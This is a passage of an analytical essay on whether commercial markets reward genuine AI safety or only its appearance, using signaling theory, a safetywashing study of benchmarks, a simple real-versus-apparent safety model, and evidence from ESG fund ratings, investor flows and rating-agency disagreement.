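# Do markets reward real AI safety or only the appearance of it?

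## What it would mean for a market to reward AI safety

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They compete for customers and capital, and they publish a good deal about what they do to keep their systems from causing harm. The "race to the top" argument is that if buyers prefer the safer developer, its rivals will lose business until they become safer too, so one careful company can raise the standard of the whole industry before any law requires it.

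Anthropic has done the most to popularise the phrase "race to the top". In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company pledged not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safety measures for them. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped the policy would push competitors to make similar pledges and eventually lead governments to write binding rules. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did release similar policies, and in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that the other companies had all followed within a few months. But the essay *Don't rely on a race to the top* notes that Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic. Rivals may also have written their policies because customers asked for them or because they saw regulation coming, and the policies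 may or may not have made their systems less dangerous.

Well before that, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) had predicted the opposite, a race to the bottom. Suppose several companies are building a similar system and the largest prize goes to whoever finishes first. One of them cuts its safety testing to gain speed. That raises its chance of winning and lowers everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut testing too. They finish in roughly the same order as they would have anyway, but with riskier systems than any of them wanted. The paper adds that the race requires a real advantage to being first, and that in some markets late entrants do better than pioneers. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, made a less qualified claim in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries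 grows* (2026), saying that all the AI labs give in to the incentives.

Both stories take competition for granted. They differ over what the competition rewards. For the race to go to the top, four things have to be true at once:

1. Buyers care about safety enough to pay for it, or to leave a developer that lacks it.
2. Buyers can tell which developer is safer.
3. The reward exceeds the cost of the safety work.
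4. Real safety is the cheapest way to earn the reward.

"Buyers" here includes investors, who buy shares in a developer, as well as customers, who buy its product. In parts of the AI market the conditions look fairly good. Customers notice and complain when a chatbot is unreliable, and *Don't rely on a race to the top* describes a chief executive promising fixes on a Sunday. Cost is a greater difficulty. Safety work requires staff, data and testing, and as Askell and colleagues point out, it also takes time and rules out some products. According to Fortune (2025), Amodei has admitted to an "incredible amount of commercial pressure", which Anthropic's safety work makes harder to bear.

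The condition that real safety be the cheapest way to earn the reward can fail even when the others hold. A developer may have buyers who care about safety, a large reward on offer and enough money to do the safety work, and still find that publicity earns the same amount for less.

### Safety, publications about safety, and signals

Safety performance is how much a developer actually reduces the likelihood or severity of harm from its systems. Amodei gave the Council on Foreign Relations the example of a model that could guide an unskilled person through biological weapons work that would otherwise require something like a PhD in virology. A safeguard improves safety performance if it makes the model refuse, even when the user poses as a student who needs help with coursework. If users routinely get past the safeguard, the developer has spent money on it but reduced the risk very little.

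Safety disclosure is what a developer publishes about its safety work, whether or not that work lowers risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the text of such disclosures rather than the work they describe. One developer's framework scored 0% on outside verification of its safeguards. The company wrote in it that qualified outsiders might see unredacted versions of its publications, but reading a fuller document does not test whether a safeguard works.

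A signal is an observable act from which buyers infer a quality they cannot see. The idea comes from the economist Michael Spence. Econlib's *Michael Spence* summarises his main example, in which productive workers get degrees partly to show employers that they are productive. Suppose an employer would pay a productive worker 200 and an unproductive one 100, but cannot tell them apart, so it offers 200 to anyone with a degree and 100 to anyone without. Earning the degree takes effort equivalent to 60 in pay for a productive worker and 120 for an unproductive one. After subtracting that effort, a productive worker nets 140 with the degree and 100 without it, so gets the degree. An unproductive worker would net only 80 with it, so does not. If the degree took effort equivalent to 60 for everyone, everyone would get one, and the employer could not use it to tell workers apart.

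A signal is informative only if it is harder to send for those who lack the quality it signals, so expense alone is not enough. Spence (2001), in *Signaling in Retrospect and the Informational Structure of Markets*, notes that signaling is simple when both sides want the truth known, but sellers often do not when buyers cannot observe quality. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026) applies the condition for informative signals to companies' environmental claims. Refitting an industrial process is expensive and hard to imitate, while any company can publish a net-zero pledge for almost nothing.

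*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies signaling theory to AI developers. Anything a company visibly does or declines to do can serve as a signal, including agreeing to an independent audit. A statement of ethical principles is informative only if the companies that make such statements reliably follow them. Rosenstock also argues that developers can send easy signals without changing their conduct, while more demanding signals may be incompatible with staying competitive.

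Amodei says that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, because it was unsure of the model's safety, and that the delay had real commercial consequences. This is better evidence than a pledge, since the company gave something up. But it does not fully meet Spence's condition, because a company whose product is not ready can also wait six months, at no extra cost, and describe the wait as caution. An outsider who sees only that the product hasn't been released would struggle to tell the two companies apart.

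### Why buyers mostly cannot see safety

Economists sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter give clothes as an example of a search good, which a shopper can inspect before buying, and wine as an example of an experience good, which the buyer can judge only after drinking it. With a credence good, the buyer may never learn the quality. Michael Darby and Edi Karni added this category in 1973, and car repair is the standard example. The car runs again, but its owner doesn't know whether it needed a new part or whether the mechanic fitted one.

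Only part of AI safety is an experience good. Customers who use a system will find out if it is rude, unreliable or prone to inventing facts. They will rarely learn from use whether its safeguards would stop a determined attacker, or how it would behave in a situation that nobody has tested. Suppose one system has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year and another has a 1-in-100 chance. The chance of a year without a disaster is 99.9% for the first and 99% for the second. A customer therefore learns almost nothing from a disaster-free year about which system it bought, even though one is ten times as dangerous as the other.

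Askell and colleagues compare the customer to an airline passenger who would like to evaluate the aviation software. They add that the developer may be wrong about its own product. This differs from car repair, where the mechanic at least knows whether he changed the part. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that nobody truly knows what a model can do until a million people are using it, and that testing beforehand gives no guarantee.

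Markets for credence goods can still work. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, derive the conditions under which prices alone keep an expert honest. Customers must be alike, and it must be much cheaper for one expert to do both the diagnosis and the treatment. Also, either the customer must be able to verify which treatment the expert provided, or the law must make the expert liable for an inadequate one. Asking a mechanic to put the old part in the trunk is a form of verification. Every earlier model in their survey assumed verifiability or liability, sometimes implicitly. The main worry with AI is what they call undertreatment, where the customer needs the careful job and gets the quick one. AI customers have no equivalent of the old part to check, and liability works poorly in the worst cases, as the next problem shows.

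### Harm to people outside the sale

Bad brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the driver. Economists call the harm to pedestrians an externality because it falls on people who neither bought nor sold the car. The buyer and seller therefore have little financial reason to prevent it. Catastrophic AI risk is an extreme case. Suppose some extra safety work would remove a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that would cost the world $1 trillion. That work is worth $1 million to the world, but only 10 cents to a customer who would bear one ten-millionth of the damage.

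Better information would not raise this customer's offer, because the customer already knows everything and is still right, in a narrow sense, to pay no more than 10 cents. Even 10 cents may be too much, because a different developer's system could cause the disaster, and the careful developer's customers would then suffer along with everyone else despite having paid for safety.

Courts could in principle make developers pay for the harm they cause. But Askell and colleagues note that a large enough harm may cost more than any company or insurer can pay, and that future generations cannot penalise anyone today.

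*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows how far commercial motives go when the harm is smaller. In its mathematical model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The chatbot occasionally does something damaging, such as giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, and the agency loses reputation or is fined. The provider and the agencies can both buy safety data, which makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. The agencies know how much the provider has invested, so there is no credence problem. Because they compete with one another, the agencies generally invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, because its investment makes every agency's chatbot safer but it captures only part of that gain when it bargains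 over fees.

Companies have a real commercial incentive to prevent ordinary accidents, but it is incomplete even when nothing is hidden from buyers. Tsoy's analysis leaves out catastrophic risk, and its main measure of welfare does not directly include harm to consumers from accidents. Buyers could still care about catastrophe, since people sometimes pay for benefits that go to strangers. The market for sustainable products depends on this.

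### From greenwashing to safetywashing

In the 1980s the environmentalist Jay Westerveld objected to the cards on which hotels asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the planet. The hotels saved on laundry, and many did little else for the environment. He called this greenwashing, a word that now covers any attempt to make a company or product look better for the environment than it is. The claim on the card was true, because reusing a towel does save water, but it misled guests about the hotel as a whole.

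Safetywashing is the same practice applied to AI. It makes a developer or product look safer than it is, and it too can consist of true statements. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for it in safety benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers report scores. They suspected that some of these tests mostly measure how capable a model is. If so, a developer could train a bigger model and advertise its higher "safety" scores without having done any safety work.

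To find out, they took 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They gave each model a single capability score, using the weighted mix of results that varied most across the models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation near 100% means that the safety benchmark ranks the models in almost the same order as a test of general ability would.

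Around half of the benchmarks were closely correlated with capability, including ETHICS, a test of everyday moral knowledge (82.2%), and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions (81.2%). Ordinary capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. On other benchmarks, more capable models tended to be less safe. They were worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards (−31.4% for human-written ones), and more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear (−66.8%). They also tended to have more knowledge useful for biological weapons (−87.5%, on a scale where a higher score is safer). A developer that chooses benchmarks closely correlated with capability can report progress while these dangers grow.

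Ren and colleagues identify public relations as one source of safetywashing, strongest when the public or regulators are watching. They criticise Google DeepMind for reporting part of a bias benchmark as a safety result when the benchmark's creators had meant that part to check question-answering. The study does not prove intent, and its correlations cover models from 2024 and earlier, so the figures for current models could well differ. A capability-linked score is still useful to customers, who are better off with a model that repeats fewer falsehoods, but they cannot use it to identify which developer put in the safety work.

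### A simple model of real and apparent safety

The fourth premise, that real safety is the cheapest way to earn the reward, is the one most easily put into numbers. Let a reputation for safety be worth R to a developer. Real safety costs c_r and its appearance alone costs c_a, which is less. Some check catches a pretender with probability p, and a pretender who is found out loses R and also pays a penalty F. The developer has three choices:

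- Do nothing, and get 0.
- Do the real work, and get R − c_r.
- Pretend, and get on average (1 − p)R − pF − c_a.

Real safety pays at least as well as pretence when R − c_r ≥ (1 − p)R − pF − c_a. Cancelling R from both sides and rearranging leaves

p(R + F) ≥ c_r − c_a.

The left side is a pretender's expected loss, and the right side is what it saves by faking. Real safety must also be at least as good as doing nothing, which requires R ≥ c_r. If R = 100, c_r = 60 and c_a = 10, a pretender saves 50.

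| Check and penalty | Real safety earns | Pretence earns |
|---|---|---|
| No check (p = 0) | 40 | 90 |
| p = 0.2, no penalty | 40 | 70 |
| p = 0.5, no penalty | 40 | 40 |
| p = 0.2, F = 150 | 40 | 40 |

If a pretender loses only its reputation when exposed, the check has to work at least half the time. If the check works one time in five, the penalty must reach 150, which is more than the reputation was worth.

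With no check, pretending earns a developer 50 more than real safety however much customers care about safety, because a higher R goes to the honest and the dishonest alike. With p = 0.2 and no penalty, R would have to rise from 100 to 250 before real safety caught up. Campaigns that make buyers care more are therefore a weak tool by themselves. If real safety cost 120 and R stayed at 100, even a perfect check would only lead developers to stop pretending and openly do nothing about safety.

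Proposals for auditing AI developers are in effect attempts to raise p and F. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) argues that audits build trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has meaningful consequences. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) expects that rigorous audits would let competition reward higher standards instead of marketing. In the model, this holds if the audits are good enough.

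The proviso matters because the model rests on two generous assumptions. One is that an honest developer never fails the check. Suppose it fails with probability q. The condition becomes (p − q)(R + F) ≥ c_r − c_a, and with p = 0.2 and q = 0.05 the necessary penalty rises from 150 to about 233. Honest developers will sometimes fail and pay that penalty, which cuts their average gain from 40 to about 23, so heavy fines combined with an unreliable test can drive out the companies they were meant to favour.

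The other assumption is that the check measures the right thing. If an auditor relied on a benchmark like TruthfulQA, a developer could pass by making its model more capable, and p would be close to zero for the pretence that matters. The check may also not take place. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which proposes certificates for AI systems that act on a user's behalf, cites the company TrustARC, which claimed to verify websites' privacy policies but often carried out no checks. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes outside assessment but warns that organisations may use it for "performative compliance", in which case they would be buying the certificate as part of c_a.

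### How far the comparison with sustainability goes

There are about two decades of data on sustainable investing and labelling, but no comparable record of whether buyers reward safe AI. The two problems have the same basic structure. Buyers can't see a factory's emissions by looking at a shirt, or a developer's security practices by reading a chatbot's answers. In both cases, most of the harm falls on people outside the transaction, and a company can spend money on improving or on only appearing to improve.

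Thousands of companies sell clothes, but only a few train frontier models. This makes AI developers easier to watch, and a change in one developer's conduct affects a large share of the industry. But it also leaves dissatisfied customers with few alternatives and auditors with few potential clients, which gives auditors a reason to avoid offending any of them.

A power station pollutes every day, so an inspector with the right instrument can measure the pollution this week. But the AI harms that matter most are rare and extreme, and some have never happened. If a company loses its reputation only after a catastrophe, the loss comes too late to prevent the harm, which is why Askell and colleagues doubt that buyers can safely wait and see.

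Sustainability also has at least one agreed unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide. Rating agencies still disagree when they combine emissions with other factors into an ESG score, which grades a company's environmental, social and governance conduct. AI safety has no such unit, so buyers who want to pay for real improvements probably have an easier time with sustainability. Where even they ended up paying for a label, it would be surprising if AI customers did better without help. The exception is safety that customers experience directly, such as a chatbot that stops inventing facts, because they benefit from it personally in a way that most people do not from someone else's emissions cuts.

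## Fund sustainability ratings and where investors put their money

A mutual fund pools many people's savings and invests them in shares or bonds. Investors can add or withdraw money when they like, so the amount moving in and out each month is a fairly direct measure of what they want. Share prices are harder to interpret because they also move with expected profits and risk. In 2016 Morningstar, a research company whose website many investors use to compare funds, gave economists an unusually clear test of whether investors reward sustainability.

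### Morningstar's globes

On March 1, 2016, Morningstar began giving sustainability ratings of one to five globes to more than 20,000 funds, which together held over $8 trillion. It based the ratings on ESG scores that another firm, Sustainalytics, had given individual companies using public documents. Morningstar averaged the scores of each fund's holdings, with more weight on larger holdings, and ranked the fund against others of its type. The top 10% got five globes, the next 22.5% four, the middle 35% three, the next 22.5% two and the bottom 10% one. A fund could therefore gain a globe without changing anything if the scores of enough similar funds fell.

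Sustainable funds may differ from other funds in size, fees or past returns, so the fact that they attract more money does not show that investors care about sustainability. Hartzmark and Sussman (2019) explain in *Do Investors Value Sustainability?* that the launch of the globes came close to a natural experiment. The launch did not change what any fund held, and the information behind the ratings was already public, though few investors would have gone to the trouble of assembling it. There were no measurable Google searches for the rating beforehand, which suggests that investors were not expecting it. In the nine months before the launch, the funds that would get five globes attracted about as much money, relative to their size, as those that would get one.

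In the 11 months after the launch, investors added about 4% to the size of five-globe funds and withdrew about 6% from one-globe funds. Hartzmark and Sussman estimate that the ratings brought $24 billion to $32 billion into five-globe funds and drove $12 billion to $15 billion out of one-globe funds. That is comparable to the effect of Morningstar's older star ratings, which rank funds by financial performance. Investors treated funds with two, three and four globes much the same.

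Each fund's page also gave its percentile rank and its raw sustainability score, in smaller type. The percentile is more informative than the globes because it determines how many globes a fund gets. But once Hartzmark and Sussman accounted for the globes, neither number had a detectable effect on flows. In June 2016, for example, Morningstar ranked 265 emerging-market funds and gave five globes to the top 26. The 26th and 27th funds probably differed little. Yet across all categories, funds that just missed the fifth globe received about 0.6% of their size less each month than funds that just got it. The finer ranking seemed to matter only at the extremes, where the bottom 3% of funds had larger outflows than other one-globe funds.

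Investors probably responded to the globes because they were easy to notice and understand. They appeared as a large picture with a label such as "High", while the raw score was hard to interpret without studying its scale. Relying on the globes was reasonable for small savers, who have little to gain from reading the methodology, and five-globe funds did hold companies with higher scores. But it gives fund managers little reason to improve a score unless the change earns another globe. An emerging-market fund that climbed from 175th to 90th would have kept its three globes and could have expected no extra money, while one that climbed from 27th to 26th would have gained a globe and could have expected more money. A simple public grade for AI developers could create the same problem.

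### The returns, and how managers reacted

Some investors may have wanted the globes because they expected to make money. Hartzmark and Sussman tested this by showing 269 MBA students and 576 online participants three similar funds and shuffling the globes among them. Both groups expected five-globe funds to earn more with less risk. When the students divided $1,000 between a fund and a savings account, they put $108 more into a five-globe fund than into a one-globe fund. Their expectations about return and risk explained over half of that difference. The remaining $48 may reflect a wish to invest sustainably for its own sake, but the margin of error on that figure runs from $1 to $95.

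The real funds' returns did not support the optimism. In the 11 months after the launch, one-globe funds earned 1.90% a month above the risk-free rate, and five-globe funds earned 1.34%. Other performance measures gave smaller gaps, some of which could easily be chance, but none showed five-globe funds doing better. Eleven months is also a short time over which to compare returns.

Gantchev, Giannetti and Li (2023) found in *Sustainability or Performance?* that managers whose funds were close to the cutoffs for the top and bottom ratings then bought high-scoring shares and sold low-scoring ones. The shares they bought did badly, and the ones they sold did well. Gaining a globe became associated with poor performance, and in less than a year investors stopped responding to changes in the globes and managers stopped trading to win them. Throughout this period, the star ratings continued to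 affect where investors put their money.

Gantchev and colleagues conclude that most investors in ordinary funds put returns first, and that a wish to do good played at most a marginal role in the original flows. This doesn't cover people who deliberately choose a sustainable fund. Other research has found them willing to give up some return. Still, the reward lasted only while it seemed to cost investors nothing. If safer AI systems turn out to be slower or less capable, demand for them could fade in the same way.

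Even while the reward lasted, funds earned it for holding companies with better scores, whether or not those companies improved. A manager can raise a fund's average score by buying shares in a company that already scores well, but the company's factories emit as much as before. Such purchases could help over time if enough of them made it cheaper for high-scoring companies to raise money. Managers can also press the companies they invest in to change, and many have publicly promised to do so.

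### Who signed the Principles for Responsible Investment

The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI) began in 2006 with support from the United Nations. Investment firms that sign them commit to considering ESG issues when choosing investments, being active owners of the companies they hold and reporting on their progress. By the end of 2020, the PRI had more than 3,000 signatories, which managed over $100 trillion. Signing is a weak signal by Spence's standard, because the requirements (a senior executive's signature, an annual fee and a yearly public report) are not much harder to meet for a firm that plans to change nothing than for one that intends to follow the principles.

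Investors still rewarded firms for signing the UN Principles for Responsible Investment. Kim and Yoon (2021), in *Analyzing Active Managers' Commitment to ESG*, studied actively managed US mutual funds and found that after a firm signed, flows into its funds rose by 4.9% a quarter for six quarters. Firms choose when to sign, so some of that growth might have happened without signing. Kim and Yoon acknowledge that their evidence on flows is weaker than the globes study's.

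Kim and Yoon then checked the funds' holdings against ESG scores from three providers, a sensible precaution because such scores often disagree. On average, the funds did not improve on any of the three sets of scores after they signed. The companies in their portfolios had slightly more controversies than before, and the signatories voted more often for management's proposals on social issues. Only "quant" funds, which select shares by computer model, improved a little. The PRI expelled no one during the study period. It introduced minimum requirements in 2018, allowed a two-year grace period and announced its first expulsions in September 2020.

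Kim and Yoon could not observe whether fund managers privately persuaded companies to behave better. Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues (2022) partly tested this in *Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?* by matching investors' holdings around the world with signatories' PRI reports. US signatories reported less of this kind of engagement than signatories elsewhere. Those that did report it had no better ESG scores in later years.

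Outside the United States, signatories had higher-scoring portfolios than non-signatories. This included signatories that said they applied ESG methods to only part of their holdings. In the United States, even signatories that claimed to apply ESG methods to all their shares scored no better than firms that had never signed, and signatories that reported no ESG work scored worse.

Customer demand probably doesn't explain why signatories outside the US behaved better. Among US signatories, those that did the least to put the principles into practice attracted the most new money. Outside the US, signatories that reported doing more had lower inflows than firms that hadn't signed. Gibson Brandon and colleagues suggest that ethical motives may be stronger in Europe, and note that European regulators were examining ESG labels more closely. Either would explain why firms kept their promises without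 a market reward.

### Fund labels under EU law

The EU's Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation, which took effect in March 2021, requires managers to classify their funds under one of three articles of the law. Article 9 funds have a sustainable investment objective, Article 8 funds promote environmental or social characteristics, and Article 6 funds do neither. Officials hoped that clearer information would lead investors to put money into greener funds and give the other funds a reason to improve.

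The first results looked encouraging. *The power of ESG transparency* (Becker, Martin and Walter, 2022) compared European funds with similar American ones, which the law did not affect. After the EU passed the law, the European funds' Morningstar ratings rose by 0.027 of a globe relative to the American funds' ratings. The rise was statistically significant but tiny, equivalent to about one fund in 37 gaining a globe and the rest staying the same. In the first four months of labelling, Article 8 and 9 funds also had higher monthly inflows than matched Article 6 funds, by 0.5 percentage points of fund size.

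Later work is less favourable. Smeets (2026), in *The Limited Effects of Regulating Greenwashing*, describes a study with Hunt Allcott, Mark Egan and Hanbin Yang that found the labels had no economically meaningful effect on flows and did not substantially change the funds' emissions or environmental scores. Investors hardly reacted when managers, under pressure from supervisors, downgraded many funds from Article 9 to Article 8 in late 2022. The newer result is probably the better guide, because Becker and colleagues had only four months of data after the labels appeared, at a time when sustainable funds were popular anyway.

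The labels reflected real differences between funds. Article 9 funds had lower emissions than Article 8 funds, and Article 8 funds scored better than Article 6 funds. Funds marketed as sustainable also drew more money, both before and after the law. But investors could already tell which funds were greener from their names and existing ratings, and many did not understand the article numbers. In an experiment, the labels alone barely changed people's choices, but adding a clear explanation moved a significant amount of money to the more sustainable funds.

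The European Commission has proposed replacing the article numbers with categories such as "ESG Basics", "Transition" and "Sustainable". A policy brief by Climate & Company (2026) reports experimental evidence that such names influence small investors at least as much as the amount of information a fund discloses. Participants consistently preferred "Sustainable" funds to "Transition" funds, which back companies that pollute but are trying to stop. Climate & Company argues that those companies may need the capital most. A label that everyone understands can still direct money away from where it would reduce pollution most.

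### Paying for impact, but not for more of it

*Do Investors Care about Impact?* (Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether investors would pay for greater impact if they knew exactly how large it was. The participants came from a Dutch association of private investors. Each chose between two funds with the same past return and risk, one of which would also save a stated amount of carbon dioxide for every €1,000 invested. The amount was 0.5 tonnes for some participants and 5 tonnes for others, with equivalents given in trees planted and kilometres flown.

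Both funds started with the same fee. Heeb and colleagues raised the fee on whichever fund a person preferred and asked again. After seven such choices, they knew roughly how much extra the person would pay for the greener fund. The choices had consequences because the researchers invested €1,000 on behalf of each of ten randomly selected participants and paid for real emissions cuts through verified projects.

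They repeated the test with wealthy investors who specialise in "impact" investing and with people who saw a weaker and a stronger green fund side by side. They also ran it with funds that differed in past returns instead of emissions. The table gives the average extra fee each group would pay on €1,000.

| Investors and what they were offered | Smaller benefit | Ten times the benefit |
|---|---|---|
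| Private investors, 0.5 or 5 tonnes saved | €42.49 | €48.78 |
| Impact investors, 0.5 or 5 tonnes saved | €48.38 | €49.64 |
| Private investors comparing 0.5 and 5 tonnes | €31.09 | €40.07 |
| Private investors comparing 0.05 and 0.5 tonnes | €28.01 | €36.89 |
| Private investors, 0.5 or 5 points more past return a year | €12.82 | €121.22 |

Investors would pay a good deal for a green fund, but not significantly more for one that saved ten times as many tonnes of emissions. They had read the numbers correctly, as 95% could recall the exact savings afterwards, and those offered 5 tonnes rated the contribution to the climate as more meaningful. The method could also detect sensitivity to size, since investors offered ten times the financial advantage would pay more than nine times as much. Seeing two green funds together made investors only slightly more sensitive to the amount saved. On average,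 they would pay €31.09 for the 0.5-tonne fund when it was the weaker option and €36.89 when it was the stronger, so they seem to have been paying for the better of the two options shown.

Participants felt equally good about choosing the green fund whether it saved half a tonne or five. Heeb and colleagues infer that financial companies have an incentive to sell that feeling, particularly when real impact costs more to provide. In the model of real and apparent safety, the reward R therefore hardly grows with the amount of real work. If AI customers behave the same way, a developer that cuts its risk tenfold will earn little more than one that makes a token improvement, even if both report their results honestly.

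In two other experiments that Heeb and colleagues discuss, however, participants did pay more for a larger benefit, which was a charitable donation stated in money. In one of them, bids rose in proportion to the donation. A sum of money is easier to compare with a fee than a tonne of carbon dioxide is, so stating the benefit in money might make buyers more discerning.

Most funds don't state their impact, and investors tend to overestimate it. Heeb, Kölbel and Weder (2025), in *Beliefs About the Climate Impact of Green Investing*, asked small investors how much of an average person's carbon footprint a €10,000 green investment would offset. The median answer was 10%. Among academic experts, the median was 2% and the most common answer was zero.

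### Fund flows in 2025 and 2026

Republican politicians in the United States have campaigned against ESG investing for several years, and US investors withdrew money from sustainable funds for 14 quarters in a row. The streak ended in the second quarter of 2026, when these funds took in nearly $3 billion, according to ESG Post's *US sustainable funds snap three-year outflow streak* (2026). Relative to their size, they still grew slightly less than US funds as a whole (0.8% compared with 1.0%). Investors withdrew $2.8 billion in the third quarter, according to Morningstar's *Global Sustainable Fund Flows Stay Positive in Q3 2026* (2026).

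European investors, who own most of the world's sustainable funds, added $9.4 billion in the same quarter, their third consecutive quarter of net purchases. That was less than 0.3% of the $3.26 trillion that the European funds already held. Demand for sustainable funds has survived the backlash, mainly in Europe, but flows this small give managers little reason to compete on sustainability.

The worldwide totals can also mislead. Investors withdrew about $55 billion from sustainable funds in the third quarter of 2025, but most of that was one pension fund moving its money from BlackRock's funds into custom ESG portfolios run by BlackRock, according to Professional Paraplanner's *Sustainable investments continue to see outflows* (2025). Without that transfer, the outflow was $7.2 billion. Investors withdrew another $27 billion in the following quarter, before Morningstar's *Global Sustainable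 Fund Flows* (2026) recorded a return to small inflows at the start of 2026.

Investors have also been moving from actively managed sustainable funds to ones that track an index. In the third quarter of 2026, US sustainable index funds took in $2.7 billion, while actively managed ones lost $5.5 billion, their 15th quarterly loss in a row. A similar shift has happened among ordinary funds, so it probably has more to do with fees than with sustainability. But it means that index rules, which often rely on company ESG scores, determine more of what sustainable funds hold.

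## Company ESG scores, greenwashing and missed climate targets

An index fund that follows ESG scores relies on agencies such as MSCI, Sustainalytics and LSEG (formerly Refinitiv) to judge companies. The agencies draw on sources such as sustainability reports and news coverage. Investors can reward real improvement without checking it themselves if the scores depend on what companies do rather than what they publish. Otherwise, investors reward well-presented disclosures.

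### Why agencies disagree about the same company

ESG rating agencies agree with each other much less than credit rating agencies do. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared the ESG scores that six agencies gave to the same 924 companies in 2014. The average correlation between two agencies' scores was 0.54 out of a maximum of 1, so one agency's score accounted for only about 29% of the variation in another's. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, and data from 2017 gave similar results. Credit ratings, which estimate whether a company will repay its debts, have a correlation of 0.99 between agencies.

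To find out why, Berg and colleagues sorted the 709 indicators behind the scores into 64 categories, such as labour practices and lobbying, and estimated how much weight each agency gave to each category. Two agencies can disagree because only one considers lobbying (a difference in scope), or because one thinks it matters more than the other does (a difference in weight). They can also measure the same thing differently. One might judge labour practices by how many workers leave each year, and another by how many sue.

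Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%, so the agencies would still disagree almost as much if they all used the same weights. AI safety grades could easily diverge in the same way, since agreeing on a list of topics would not settle how to measure any of them.

Some of the measurement problem comes from the agencies' overall impressions of companies. An agency that scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in others too. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after accounting for which company and category the agency was grading.

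Disagreement among rating agencies weakens companies' incentive to improve. A company that cuts its workplace accidents may rise in one agency's ranking and stay the same in another's, so its managers can't tell what investors will reward. They may also learn to satisfy one agency's formula and neglect everything it leaves out. Companies can't, however, shop around for the most generous agency, as they can with credit ratings, because investors, not the companies being graded, pay for ESG scores.

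Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that the scores, though noisy, contain useful information about share returns. They oppose forcing agencies to use one standard method, because that would lock in an imperfect measure and make it easier for companies to manipulate. But a score can help predict returns without measuring pollution well, and agencies that agreed with one another could all be wrong in the same way. To find out whether the scores reflect real conduct, researchers need to compare them with something other than share returns or other agencies' scores.

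### Scores that rise with promises

For *What you see is not what you get*, Kathan, Utz and colleagues (2025) had research assistants search news sites, campaign groups' websites and social media for claims that companies in the STOXX Europe 600, an index of large European firms, had misled people about the environment. The assistants found 417 cases between 2015 and 2023, counting each company at most once a year. Four researchers then graded how serious each case was.

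About 17% of companies in the quarter of the sample with the highest LSEG scores faced an accusation in a given year, compared with under 2% in the lowest quarter. Large companies get higher scores and more attention from journalists, which explains part of the gap. But accusations also rose with scores among the largest companies in each group, from 11 cases in the lowest-scoring quarter to 138 in the highest.

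Kathan and colleagues then built two measures of environmental performance:

- **Apparent performance** covers what a company announces, such as an emissions target, a water policy or a partnership with an environmental group.
- **Real performance** covers greenhouse gas emissions per euro of revenue and the number of reported incidents, such as damage to landscapes or problems at suppliers.

The study weighted the items in each measure by how well they helped explain the greenwashing cases. LSEG's ESG scores had a correlation of 0.57 with apparent performance and −0.26 with real performance, so companies with higher scores tended to announce more and perform worse in practice. Between 2015 and 2023, average apparent performance rose by about 40%, while real performance hardly changed.

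The first correlation is partly an artifact of shared data, because the items measuring apparent performance and LSEG's scores both come from LSEG's database. Bloomberg's scores avoid most of this overlap and gave weaker correlations in the same directions (0.38 and −0.18).

Company size may explain part of the negative correlation with real performance, because Kathan and colleagues counted incidents without adjusting for it. Large companies have more incidents and more staff to write sustainability reports. LSEG also grades companies against others in their industry, so a power company can earn a high score by being cleaner than other power companies while still emitting far more than a bank. The figures are good evidence that ESG scores are a poor guide to environmental impact, but weaker evidence that companies with higher scores do more environmental harm.

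In *Tilting the wrong firms?*, Bams and van der Kroft (2022) dealt with the industry problem by comparing each company only with its direct competitors. They divided 169 pieces of information into promises (reports, policies, activities and targets) and results (such as emissions, injuries and controversies). One company ranked above another only if it did at least as well on every item and better on at least one. If one company had lower emissions but more injuries, the comparison counted as a draw. This avoided having to decide how much weight to give injuries relative to emissions.

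Bams and van der Kroft's 2026 rewrite of *Tilting the wrong firms?* uses data on 9,130 companies in 77 countries. The table shows how many standard deviations each agency's score changes when a company's promises or results improve by one standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between a company and the average.

| Agency | Better promises | Better results |
|---|---|---|
| MSCI | +0.39 | No clear change |
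| FTSE | +0.55 | No clear change |
| S&P | +0.55 | −0.03 |
| Sustainalytics | +0.19 | −0.05 |

Sustainalytics, whose scores determined the first Morningstar globes, paid the least attention to promises, but its scores didn't rise with better results either.

Emissions are a good example because companies can measure them. Adopting a policy or target on carbon dioxide was associated with a score 0.15 to 0.76 points higher on a ten-point scale, depending on the agency. Actual emissions had no clear effect on the scores from MSCI, FTSE and Sustainalytics. At S&P, a 1% cut in emissions added 0.00021 points to the score, so halving emissions would add about 0.015 points, a tenth of the smallest gain from adopting a policy or target.

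### Are the promises worth rewarding?

A score that responds to promises could still be useful if companies kept them, but the 2022 and 2026 versions of the paper give opposite answers on whether they do.

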